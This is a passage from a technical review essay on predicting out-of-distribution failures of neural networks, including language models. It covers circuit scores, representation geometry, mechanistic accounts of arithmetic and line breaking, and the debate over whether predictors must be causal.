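Source validation accuracy is ID accuracy, measured on held-out pictures from the training domains. CKA is a common measure of how similarly two sets of internal activations arrange the same inputs or categories. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures are incomplete because two networks can produce the same activations through different computations.

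The practical difference is modest for someone who can test only a few models on the target domain. With cartoons as the target, testing the top five models by CAS was enough to find the best one, while ranking by source validation accuracy required testing seven and ranking by ATC required 18. Among the vision transformers alone, CAS had a correlation of 0.91 on PACS, DDB had 0.89, and CSS had 0.98 with its calibration data. But the pool probably contains only 12 vision transformers, too few to distinguish 0.91 from 0.89.

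CAS also depends on having several training domains. When Banerjee and colleagues calculated it from a single domain, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. With one domain, the score could measure only how distinct the classes' circuits were from one another. Source validation accuracy was a better predictor on all three collections, so someone with data from only one hospital or camera would be better off using that.

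### What the ranking guarantee covers

Banerjee and colleagues prove that CAS will rank models correctly if there are enough domains, but the proof covers only part of the way from circuits to accuracy. Imagine averaging CAS over every domain a model might ever meet. For two models, let $m$ be the difference between these ideal averages, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference from one domain to the next. If the researcher calculates CAS from $M$ domains drawn at random, the probability that the two models come out in the wrong order is at most

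$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

With $m = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and three domains, the bound is 1/3. If the models are closer, with $m = 0.05$, it is 4/3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem describes what happens with many domains, but these collections have only three or five for training. Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches are also not a random sample of all possible kinds of picture.

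More importantly, this result is only about recovering the ideal ranking by CAS. To conclude that the models will also be in order of OOD accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher ideal CAS. They prove a related result for the extreme case, in which a model is right about every picture in every domain. If the domains overlap enough, that model's circuits for a class must have a part in common across domains. For models that make mistakes, the assumption rests on the measured correlation, so the theorem gives no independent reason to expect the correlation of 0.88 to hold for a different set of models.

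### Robustness or training method?

The 48 models clustered by training method. Those trained with ERM had low CAS and low OOD accuracy, those trained with IRM had high CAS and high OOD accuracy, and those trained with CORAL or DANN were in between. Banerjee and colleagues also report that CAS differs much more between training methods than between models trained with the same method.

This leaves open the possibility that CAS mostly detects how a model was trained. Suppose all the IRM models had the highest accuracy, followed by all the CORAL models, then all the DANN models, then all the ERM models. A score that depended only on the training method could then have a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. If the CORAL and DANN models were completely mixed, the correlation would still be 0.92. The real groups probably overlap more than this, which would lower the correlation, but reaching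 0.88 doesn't require much information beyond the training method, which a forecaster usually knows already.

There is some evidence that CAS contains more than that. Among models trained with the same method, it ranked the architectures with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, and among models with the same architecture, it ranked the training choices with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. But each comparison fixes only the training method or the architecture, and the architecture is just as easy to look up. Only three models remain when both are fixed. All the models also used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show whether CAS can distinguish models that have the same recipe but different seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found that ID accuracy fails in that case.

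The order of the training methods is itself surprising. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed called DomainBed because earlier researchers had compared such methods with different networks, data and tuning. They gave each of nine methods 20 random settings for every test domain, repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, and on the three collections that Banerjee and colleagues later used, ERM did better than IRM:

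| OOD accuracy in DomainBed | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ERM's strong results to a larger network, varied alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning. Banerjee and colleagues altered their pictures in a similar way, but they trained only adapters, used mostly other architectures and fixed the strength of the IRM penalty in advance. IRM may have been better under those conditions. In that case, CAS succeeded on a set of models in which the methods that encourage stable circuits also happened to do best. A more demanding test would include well-tuned ERM models at least as accurate as the IRM ones. If CAS still ranked IRM first, it would be measuring the training method rather than robustness.

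Measurement noise may add to the difference between the training methods. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) criticize existing ways of finding circuits because the results depend strongly on the chosen dataset. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by extracting circuits from different pictures of the same domain. On PACS, these circuits differed by 0.10 on average, where 0 means identical, while circuits from different domains differed by 0.50, so most of the difference between domains is real. But the difference within a domain was larger for ERM models (0.12) than for IRM models (0.07), which would lower ERM's scores a little even if its circuits were equally stable across domains.

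### Where did the accuracies come from?

The ranking's reliability depends on the models' accuracies, but the paper is inconsistent about where those came from. Banerjee and colleagues write in the main text that they measured each model's accuracy on the domain it hadn't trained on, but in a footnote that they took the true accuracies from the DomainBed repository.

The footnote can't be right for all 48 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used only ResNet-50 for these collections, and three quarters of the 48 models have a different architecture. The repository's figures also rank the methods in the opposite order, with ERM above IRM. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces the PACS figures as 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM, and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists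 40.9% and 33.9% for DomainNet. Banerjee and colleagues report an average OOD accuracy of about 60% on DomainNet, 18 points above the best method in the original DomainBed study. Their accuracies more likely come from their own measurements.

It is also unclear what the reported accuracy measures. In tests of different settings on PACS, OOD accuracy rises from 68.4% when the circuit keeps 5 units per layer to 78.2% when it keeps 164. The number of units kept in the circuit shouldn't affect the full model's accuracy, so these figures may be for the circuit alone, with the rest of the adapter units disabled. If the main results use the same kind of figure, CAS predicts how well the extracted circuits work on new pictures, which is related to but different from the full model's accuracy.

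A smaller concern is that the researchers used the number of units per layer that gave the highest correlation with OOD accuracy (30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet). Someone without OOD labels couldn't have chosen the numbers this way, although they might have found similar ones using the circuits' accuracy on familiar pictures. This doesn't change the conclusion much on PACS, where all but one of the other settings still gave a higher correlation than source validation accuracy did (0.73).

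### Clouds of points

Chou and colleagues study representation geometry rather than circuits. For each picture, they take the list of numbers that a network produces just before its final classifier and treat it as a point in space. Pictures of cats form one cloud of points and pictures of trucks another, and the markers describe the clouds' shape.

To see what the markers measure, imagine projecting two clouds onto a small number of random directions. With enough directions, a flat boundary can still separate the clouds, and with too few they overlap. Chou and colleagues call the smallest number that keeps the clouds separable at least half the time $N_{\text{crit}}$. For $P$ clouds, it equals

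$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which a class's cloud of points varies, with more weight on the points that matter for the boundary. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its center. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ runs from 0 to 1. It is low when the network has compressed the clouds too much, and it approaches 0 if each cloud collapses to a single point.

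With two clouds, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 20/1.8, or 11.1, for a dimension of 10, and 5.6 for a dimension of 5. Clouds with fewer dimensions are thus easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that networks with such clouds did worse on new data. They argue that a network with low dimension and utility has specialized too much. It relies on a small set of features that suit the training classes, such as grass for recognizing cows, and has discarded information that other tasks would need.

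Chou and colleagues trained networks on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, froze everything except the final classifier, and trained a new classifier for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. OOD performance here means how well the old features support a classifier trained on labeled examples of new classes. In the circuit studies, the classes stay the same and the style of picture changes. A network could do well on Chou and colleagues' task and still fail to recognize one of its original classes, such as cats, in foggy pictures.

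The first experiment covered five architectures, with two optimizers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network had training accuracy above 99% and ID test accuracy between 88% and 95%, but performance on the new classes varied widely. Effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with performance on the new classes across architectures, model sizes and optimizers, while ID accuracy correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently. The markers worked about as well when calculated from the training images. A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, was also a strong predictor, so the more elaborate theory may not be necessary for prediction.

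High dimension indicates better generalization only among networks that have learned their task about equally well. Networks with random weights have very high dimension and generalize poorly. The relation also disappeared when the researchers kept the classes the same and corrupted the CIFAR-10 images with noise, brightness changes and similar effects. On those images, ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not completely reliable.

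### Two sets of weights for each architecture

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 ImageNet architectures from PyTorch, a widely used software library that offers two sets of trained weights for each, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. If one set had both higher dimension and higher utility, the researchers predicted that it would do better on nine other collections, which included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin images. If the two markers disagreed, they made no prediction. These are three of the results:

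| Architecture | Weights | Dimension | Utility | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y (1.6GF) | v1 | 11.06 | 0.933 | 78.0% | 87.5% | 42.8% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.9% | 79.5% | 25.9% | |
| WideResNet (50_2) | v1 | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 81.1% | 27.6% | 8 of 9 |
| | v2 | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 82.3% | 28.0% | |
| ViT (H_14) | v1 | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 99.6% | 46.9% | 1 of 9 |
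| | v2 | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 99.6% | 55.2% | |

For RegNet, the weights with lower ImageNet accuracy were 17 points better on aircraft. Across all architectures with a prediction, the markers were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Those 126 comparisons correspond to 14 architectures, although the paper's text counts 15. The paper gives 37% for choosing by ID accuracy, which matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons used for the markers, ID accuracy would have been right 40 times, or 32%, with one tie.

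A predictor that is right in 32% of two-way choices is easy to beat by doing the opposite. Always choosing v1 would have been correct in 85 of the 126 comparisons, just seven fewer than the markers. The whole difference comes from WideResNet, the only architecture for which the markers favored v2. Someone who had tried a few architectures and noticed that the v2 training recipes produce less reusable features could have done nearly as well without measuring any geometry. The 126 comparisons are also less varied than they might seem, since 8 of the 14 architectures are RegNets.

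Still, the markers did not simply favor v1 everywhere. They gave no prediction for six architectures, and if the figure of 67 of 180 is right, v2 won about half of the 54 comparisons there, so neither set of weights had a clear advantage across the six as a group. Among the other 14 architectures, v2 won most of the comparisons for three, and the markers correctly favored it for one of these, WideResNet.

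The two models the markers missed are the largest vision transformers. The markers favored the v1 weights for both, but were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. They were right in 7 of 9 for the smallest vision transformer, so the failure isn't common to all transformers. The advantage of either set of weights also depends on keeping the features frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new classes, v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but both sets reached similar accuracy by the end.

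## Can a model's failures be worked out from its known algorithm?

Circuit scores and geometry markers are useful for forecasting because researchers have seen them go with robustness in other models. A forecaster who knows a model's algorithm may not need other models. She can work out where the algorithm gives wrong answers, much as a programmer can find a bug by reading the code. This takes four steps:

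1. Describe the algorithm the model uses.
2. Find inputs on which that algorithm must give a different answer from the intended function.
3. State the expected error, including how often it should occur.
4. Test the model on those inputs, and on similar inputs that the algorithm should get right.

If a model follows EQUAL-COUNT when the task is to check nesting, we can expect it to wrongly answer True on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. Failures are harder to predict in real models because someone first has to discover the algorithm.

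### Looking one digit ahead

Addition illustrates all four steps. Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 255 is 4 rather than 3 only because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the middle column, which then adds up to 10 and carries a 1 into the first.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models of the time looked only one digit ahead. They got the idea from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. While these models were writing the first digit of a three-digit answer, a linear classifier could read the second digit from their internal states much better than the third.

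Suppose a model is adding $k$ numbers, and the digits in the next column to the right add up to $t$. That column may also receive a carry from further right, which is at most $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. A model that sees only $t$ knows that the carry into the current column lies between

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

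If the two values are equal, the model can write the right digit. If they differ, the researchers assume that it picks one at random. With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1, so the values differ only when $t = 9$. The rule therefore predicts that the model will have no difficulty with 147 + 293, where the middle digits add up to 13, but only a 50% chance of getting 147 + 255 right, because there they add up to 9.

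To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Middle digits add up to | Carry from the last column | Prediction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but 9 (three sets) | Varies | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 9 | Yes | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly predicted where the models would fail but overestimated how often. Always guessing "carry" or always guessing "no carry" would average 50% over the last two rows. Both models did better than that, so they must have had some information about the last column.

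The paper also reports a very close match on ordinary sums. It predicts that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time, and Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But this prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common, since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to it, so the rule should predict about 95%. The paper's prediction is close to Gemma's score because it underestimates how often hard sums occur and overestimates how often the models get them wrong, and these two errors partly cancel out.

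Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more values of $t$ are ambiguous. When the prompt included one solved example, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted. Without an example, Gemma's accuracy with seven numbers was 36%, half of the predicted 72%. Something besides limited lookahead must have gone wrong, and the researchers suspect that the models' training data contained few sums this long.

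The most demanding test used a different model, Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. Llama got the first digit right in every hard three-digit sum, so the rule doesn't hold within a token. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that it would still hold between tokens. If so, in six-digit sums Llama would handle a carry from the digit just after the first token, but not one that starts further right and passes through that digit. As predicted, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply only in the second case.

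### An illusion in line breaks

In the addition study, the failing inputs followed from the rule itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found theirs by looking at what else the same components do. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the company Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives a row of tokens with nothing to show how many characters each one has. It solves the problem in four stages:

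1. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break into a count of characters.
2. Other heads, partly the same ones, measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the count with the width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so together they estimate how many characters remain.
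4. The model compares that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and breaks the line if the word won't fit.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional part of its internal state. A boundary head in effect rotates this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Replacing the stored count with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction of a line break accordingly.

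The main example is a text with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, including the preceding space and the full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues then checked what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. At a line break, some of these heads normally attend to the previous line break. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, they instead attended to the marker `@@`, after which it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that `@@` would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum text without changing the line length, the heads attended to it as expected, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The marker also misled the model when it was asked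 which of two pieces of text was shorter.

To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those looked like code or separators. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the line-break prediction more, which supports the proposed cause.

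This forecast is less precise than the one for addition. Gurnee and colleagues did not calculate how wrong the count should be or how far the probability should fall. Nobody could have deduced `@@` from the four stages alone, because the researchers found it by watching the heads on text very different from the prose they had used to work out the counting. Their account also leaves out how the model combines earlier lines of different widths and how it handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks, so other models may not have the same weakness.

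### Drift in generated motion

A forecast can also concern a model's outputs as a group. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to plan paths through a maze. The training paths had lengths spread evenly over a range. They found that the model learned to produce plausible paths but made too many long ones.

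They attribute this to small errors that push the measured quantity more in one direction than the other. For example, a slight detour barely changes the look of a path but makes it longer. In their simplest illustration, a quantity has two values, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each making up half the training data. Let $K_{12}$ be the probability that an error makes an $r_1$ sequence measure as $r_2$, and $K_{21}$ the probability of the reverse. The share of generated sequences that measure as $r_2$ is then

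$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(K_{12} - K_{21}).$$

If $K_{12}$ is 0.20 and $K_{21}$ is 0.05, the share rises from 50% to 57.5%. If the two probabilities are equal, the errors cancel and the shares stay at 50%.

For real data, the researchers imitate a diffusion model's errors by replacing short pieces of each training sequence with similar pieces from other sequences, adding noise if the replacements don't vary enough. They call this procedure a data deviation kernel and base it on earlier findings about how diffusion models go wrong. They then measure the altered sequences to get a predicted distribution.

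They tested the predictions on five systems. The tent map and logistic map are simple formulas that produce a sequence of numbers, and a setting $r$ controls how the sequence behaves. In the tent map, each number is $r$ times the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, where $x$ is the previous number. The last two columns give the distance from the trained models' distributions, averaged over three random seeds. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal.

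| System | Quantity | Predicted drift | Distance if one assumes no drift | Distance with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Period | Almost none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tent map | $r$ | Too many middle values, too few high ones | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Logistic map | $r$ | Too many fairly high values, too few at the top | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Double pendulum | Energy | Toward higher energy | 0.15 | 0.05 |
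| Maze | Path length | Toward longer paths, in a narrower range | 0.39 | 0.14 |

For the tent map, the models did produce too many sequences with $r$ between about 1.1 and 1.4 and too few with $r$ above 1.5. The predictions reduced the error by roughly two thirds for the tent map, pendulum and maze, but by less than half for the logistic map. They did not reduce it for the sine wave, where there was little drift to predict.

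Most of these forecasts use some information from the finished model, because the researchers set the strength of the imitated errors to match the size of the model's own errors, though not their direction. For the sine wave and the two maps, they also chose the strength without using the model, by increasing it until the predicted drift settled into a stable shape. On the tent and logistic maps, these forecasts were 0.037 and 0.042 away from the models, compared with 0.019 and 0.017 for the forecasts calibrated to the models' errors. They were about twice as far off, but still much better than assuming no drift.

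The forecast doesn't seem to depend much on the details of diffusion models' errors. Random noise of the same overall size gave distances of 0.046 and 0.050 on the two maps. Much of the drift therefore comes from how the measurement turns small errors into changes in $r$, which anyone can study before training a model. A transformer also drifted on the tent map, but Nishi and colleagues had no kernel for transformers, so they made no prediction for it.

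The account also implies that showing the model more of the under-represented sequences won't help much, because the errors will still push in the same direction. This was true in four of the five systems, but in the maze the extra sequences reduced the drift from 0.39 to 0.17. It worked better to recode the training data so that small errors move about as much probability one way as the other. This reduced the drift to about 0.04 or less in all five systems.

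### Two accounts of arithmetic

The algorithm of a small network trained only on modular addition is known in much more detail. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs, and much later became almost perfect on the rest. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

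The network places each number on several circles and adds numbers by adding angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes five values, one for each circle, and $\alpha_k$ is the circle's weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. With only one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one, but an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on the others. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, while removing everything else from the scores made it slightly better.

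This algorithm gives the right answer for every pair, so a network that uses it should succeed on pairs that were not in the training data. The network did succeed on them, but the researchers knew this before they worked out the algorithm, so the new tests were their ablations.

However, the network should fail on a number that never appeared in training, even though its method of adding is correct. It receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 57 comes after 56, so it has to learn from training where each number belongs on the circles. The experiment did not test this prediction, since the training set contained 30% of all pairs and each number appeared in about 68 of those training pairs.

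In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama3-8B and three other language models did arithmetic with a much less tidy method, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to narrow patterns and raised the scores of answers that fit them. For 226 − 68, one such neuron favored answers between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as an even first number. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one kind of pattern. Disabling all the neurons of one kind lowered accuracy on problems that matched that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

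If a model relies on memorized patterns like these, it should do worse on numbers that the patterns don't cover. But Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that Llama represents as a single token, up to 1,000, so they did not test this either. To explain Llama's errors within that range, they compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the failed problems, contrary to their first idea that too few did. The heuristics gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems, which fit their second idea. This is weak evidence for the account, since a right answer that loses to a wrong one will often have had less support anyway.

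Later work has extended both accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition with a kind of logarithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a model that adds numbers shown as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on ordinary addition, how text is split into tokens determines whether periodic representations develop.

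Large language models also represent numbers partly as waves. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work that could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed a sine wave. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) examined a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on, even when its internal representation of numbers improved. Someone who inferred a general method of addition from that representation would have wrongly predicted that the model could add longer numbers.

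### When is a derivation convincing?

It matters whether a prediction was made before the failure was known, because known failures are easy to explain. Researchers already knew that language models struggled with long sums, so that fact could not test the lookahead rule. The six-digit sums were a test because the rule had to predict which of them Llama would get wrong.

A precise prediction is also less likely to come true by luck. Almost any theory of how a model adds predicts more errors on longer sums, but few predict that the first digit will be unreliable when the middle digits add up to 9 and nearly perfect when they add up to 8 or 10. The prediction about the illusion in the line-break study falls between these two in precision. The researchers chose the marker and named the heads it should distract before they tested it, but they did not predict the size of the effect.

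The account also has to cover anything else that affects the answer. The models did better than the lookahead rule predicted because they had partial information about the last column, and Gemma did much worse on long sums because of some other problem. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes four stages of addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it covers only familiar kinds of sum and shows only what information can be read from each layer, not whether the model uses it. Such an account can suggest where to look for errors, but it isn't complete enough to determine what they will be. Even a description that fits all the familiar data may not match the model on new data.

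Even a complete description of the algorithm reveals only the errors that the algorithm itself produces. In the PriceTag task, the two checks are correct for every price, so nobody could derive Llama's mistakes from them. Predicting those mistakes would also require knowing when the model carries out a check badly.

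## Must a measured structure cause a behavior in order to predict it?

A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. A structure measured inside a model may likewise predict a behavior without causing it. For example, an attention head that tracks nesting might help produce NESTED answers, or it might be a by-product of whatever produces them. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters for a forecast.

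Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably predict its behavior. Many of the features they examined in Llama predicted correct answers on in-distribution data. Far fewer did on out-of-distribution data, and those were the features that had a causal effect on the answers. Li and colleagues reply that a strategy can leave traces that reveal it without helping to carry it out.

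Chou and colleagues defend their geometry markers by comparing them to blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. But this comparison supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues make. High blood pressure contributes to strokes whether or not a doctor knows how, so it is an example of a cause whose mechanism was once unknown, not of a measurement that predicts an outcome without contributing to it. Chou and colleagues also cite drugs that relieved depression decades before researchers understood serotonin's role in mood, but that example concerns treatment rather than prediction.

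### Flattening the attention heads

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads help produce NESTED answers. They flattened the attention of every head, so that all models got the same treatment, and measured OOD accuracy again. Violation-detecting heads, which favor violations of nesting, and sign-matching heads, which favor positions with the same status as the last position, predicted about equally well that a model would follow NESTED.

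Flattening attention patterns lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help the model notice bad nesting. It raised OOD accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, so these models had leaned toward NESTED despite their attention patterns. Flattening one head at a time or replacing each head's pattern with its average had smaller effects in the same directions.

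The string `())(` illustrates a possible reason. Only its third position is a violation. A violation-detecting head favors that position, but a sign-matching head favors the other three because the last position is not a violation. The last position is never a violation in the OOD strings, since they all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Sign-matching heads therefore draw on positions without violations, which could push the model toward True. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning NESTED or a mechanism that malfunctions under the shift.

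But the reversal depends on how one classifies the heads:

| Task | Data used to classify the heads | Head type | OOD accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | OOD | Violation-detecting | Falls |
| Parentheses | OOD | Sign-matching | Rises |
| Parentheses | ID | Violation-detecting | Tends to fall |
| Parentheses | ID | Sign-matching | Tends to fall |
| Questions | ID | Main Auxiliary-Detecting | Hardly changes |

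The forecasts from ID data used heads classified on that data, and for those heads the ablations are consistent with a supporting role. The reversal appears only when heads are classified on OOD data, which a forecaster wouldn't have. On OOD strings, a head that always avoided violations would also count as sign-matching, so the two classifications may select somewhat different heads. The reversal still shows that a structure can be associated with a rule while working against it, but not that the heads used in the original forecasts did so.

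The ablations also show that a causal test on familiar data can mislead. Flattening all attention reduced ID accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). Testing only on ID strings would have suggested that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

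In the question-formation task, Li and colleagues ablated the Main Auxiliary-Detecting heads in all 59 models that had them. Replacing the heads' attention with its average pattern raised mean OOD accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and flattening it lowered the mean by 0.7 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and every model remained perfect on ID questions. The heads therefore seem to predict the hierarchical rule without being needed for it, although opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out in the average, and backup circuits could have compensated for the loss of a real contribution. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the parentheses task as "not a general result but a proof of existence".

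### Ranking models and judging answers

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Li and colleagues compare many models and forecast which rule each will follow. A by-product is useful for this as long as models that learn NESTED tend to develop it and other models don't. The ranking of models doesn't depend on whether the by-product affects behavior in any particular one.

Huang and colleagues study one model and forecast whether each of its answers is right. The model's weights are the same for every input, so any trace its strategy leaves in them can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The forecaster needs a measurement that changes when the computation goes wrong. An intermediate step of that computation is a natural thing to measure if the model sometimes fails at that step.

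A measured structure can predict a behavior without causing it. In the diffusion language model described earlier, an internal direction predicted correctness but had no measurable effect on it. However, that predictor had to be refitted for each new task, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' narrower claim that causal features predict more reliably when the data shifts.

### When a correlation stops working

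Suppose 100 models come from the same training recipe and 50 of them follow NESTED. A head appears in 40 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. A developer who picks a model with the head has a 40/45, or 89%, chance of getting one that follows NESTED. Now suppose she changes the recipe to reward the head during training, and all 100 models develop it. If the head is a by-product that plays no part in the rule, there may still be only 50 models that follow NESTED, and the head no longer predicts which ones they are.

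Picking from the original 100 models was safe because it didn't change the relationship between the head and the rule. That relationship may not hold when people use the measurement to design the training, or try different recipes until the head appears. Similarly, shape bias and robustness rose together when networks trained on stylized pictures, but not when they trained on edge maps.

Chou and colleagues suggest that their markers could inspire new training penalties and rules for when to stop training. Training with the markers would be riskier than using them to choose between finished models, because a network with random weights already has a very high effective dimension, so a penalty that only raises dimension could make features less useful. Chou and colleagues leave the causal mechanisms to future work.

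Statisticians make a related argument about causes in the world. If the process that produces an outcome stays the same everywhere, a predictor that uses only the outcome's causes should stay accurate despite large changes in everything else. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks with data on health, employment, education and similar subjects. In all 16, predictors that used every available feature were more accurate than predictors that used only causes, both on familiar data and in new domains.

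One task was to predict who has diabetes. Education and former smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure and high cholesterol counted as effects. Across the tasks that included effects of the outcome, using those effects as predictors along with the causes improved accuracy in new domains. A marker can thus help predict a disease even when the disease causes the marker.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) explains when each kind of predictor should win. In a simplified version of its example, the outcome is

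$$y = ax + sr + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is a cause, $r$ is a non-causal feature, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Let $r$ and $\varepsilon$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent. During training $s = 1$, so a model that uses both features learns to predict $ax + r$, and a model that uses only the cause learns to predict $ax$. If $s$ then changes, their mean squared errors are

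$$1 + (1-s)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + s^2.$$

With no change, the error is 1 using both features and 2 using only the cause. If the relation with $r$ reverses and $s = -1$, the error using both features rises to 5, while the error using only the cause stays at 2. The two models are equally good at $s = 1/2$, so the non-causal feature is worth using until it has lost half its original effect.

Machlanski and colleagues point out that in three of the datasets with the largest gaps, many non-causal features barely changed their relation to the outcome, while some supposed causes changed a lot. They suspect wrong labels or unmeasured causes. In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues also blame unmeasured causes, and argue that non-causal features help because they carry information about those causes. Nastl and Hardt question whether ordinary datasets meet the theory's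 assumptions, but don't dispute the theory itself.

These studies are about what causes an outcome in the world, not which part of a network causes its answer, but the same reasoning applies to a trace inside a model. The trace remains a good predictor as long as its relation to the behavior is stable enough. For example, when Li and colleagues applied the head rule to models with unfamiliar training settings, its forecasts became weaker but were still better than chance.

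### What causal tests can establish

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general case for causal evidence. They separate three questions, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

- Do certain internal states go with refusal? Observation can answer this.
- Does changing those states change how often the model refuses? This requires an intervention.
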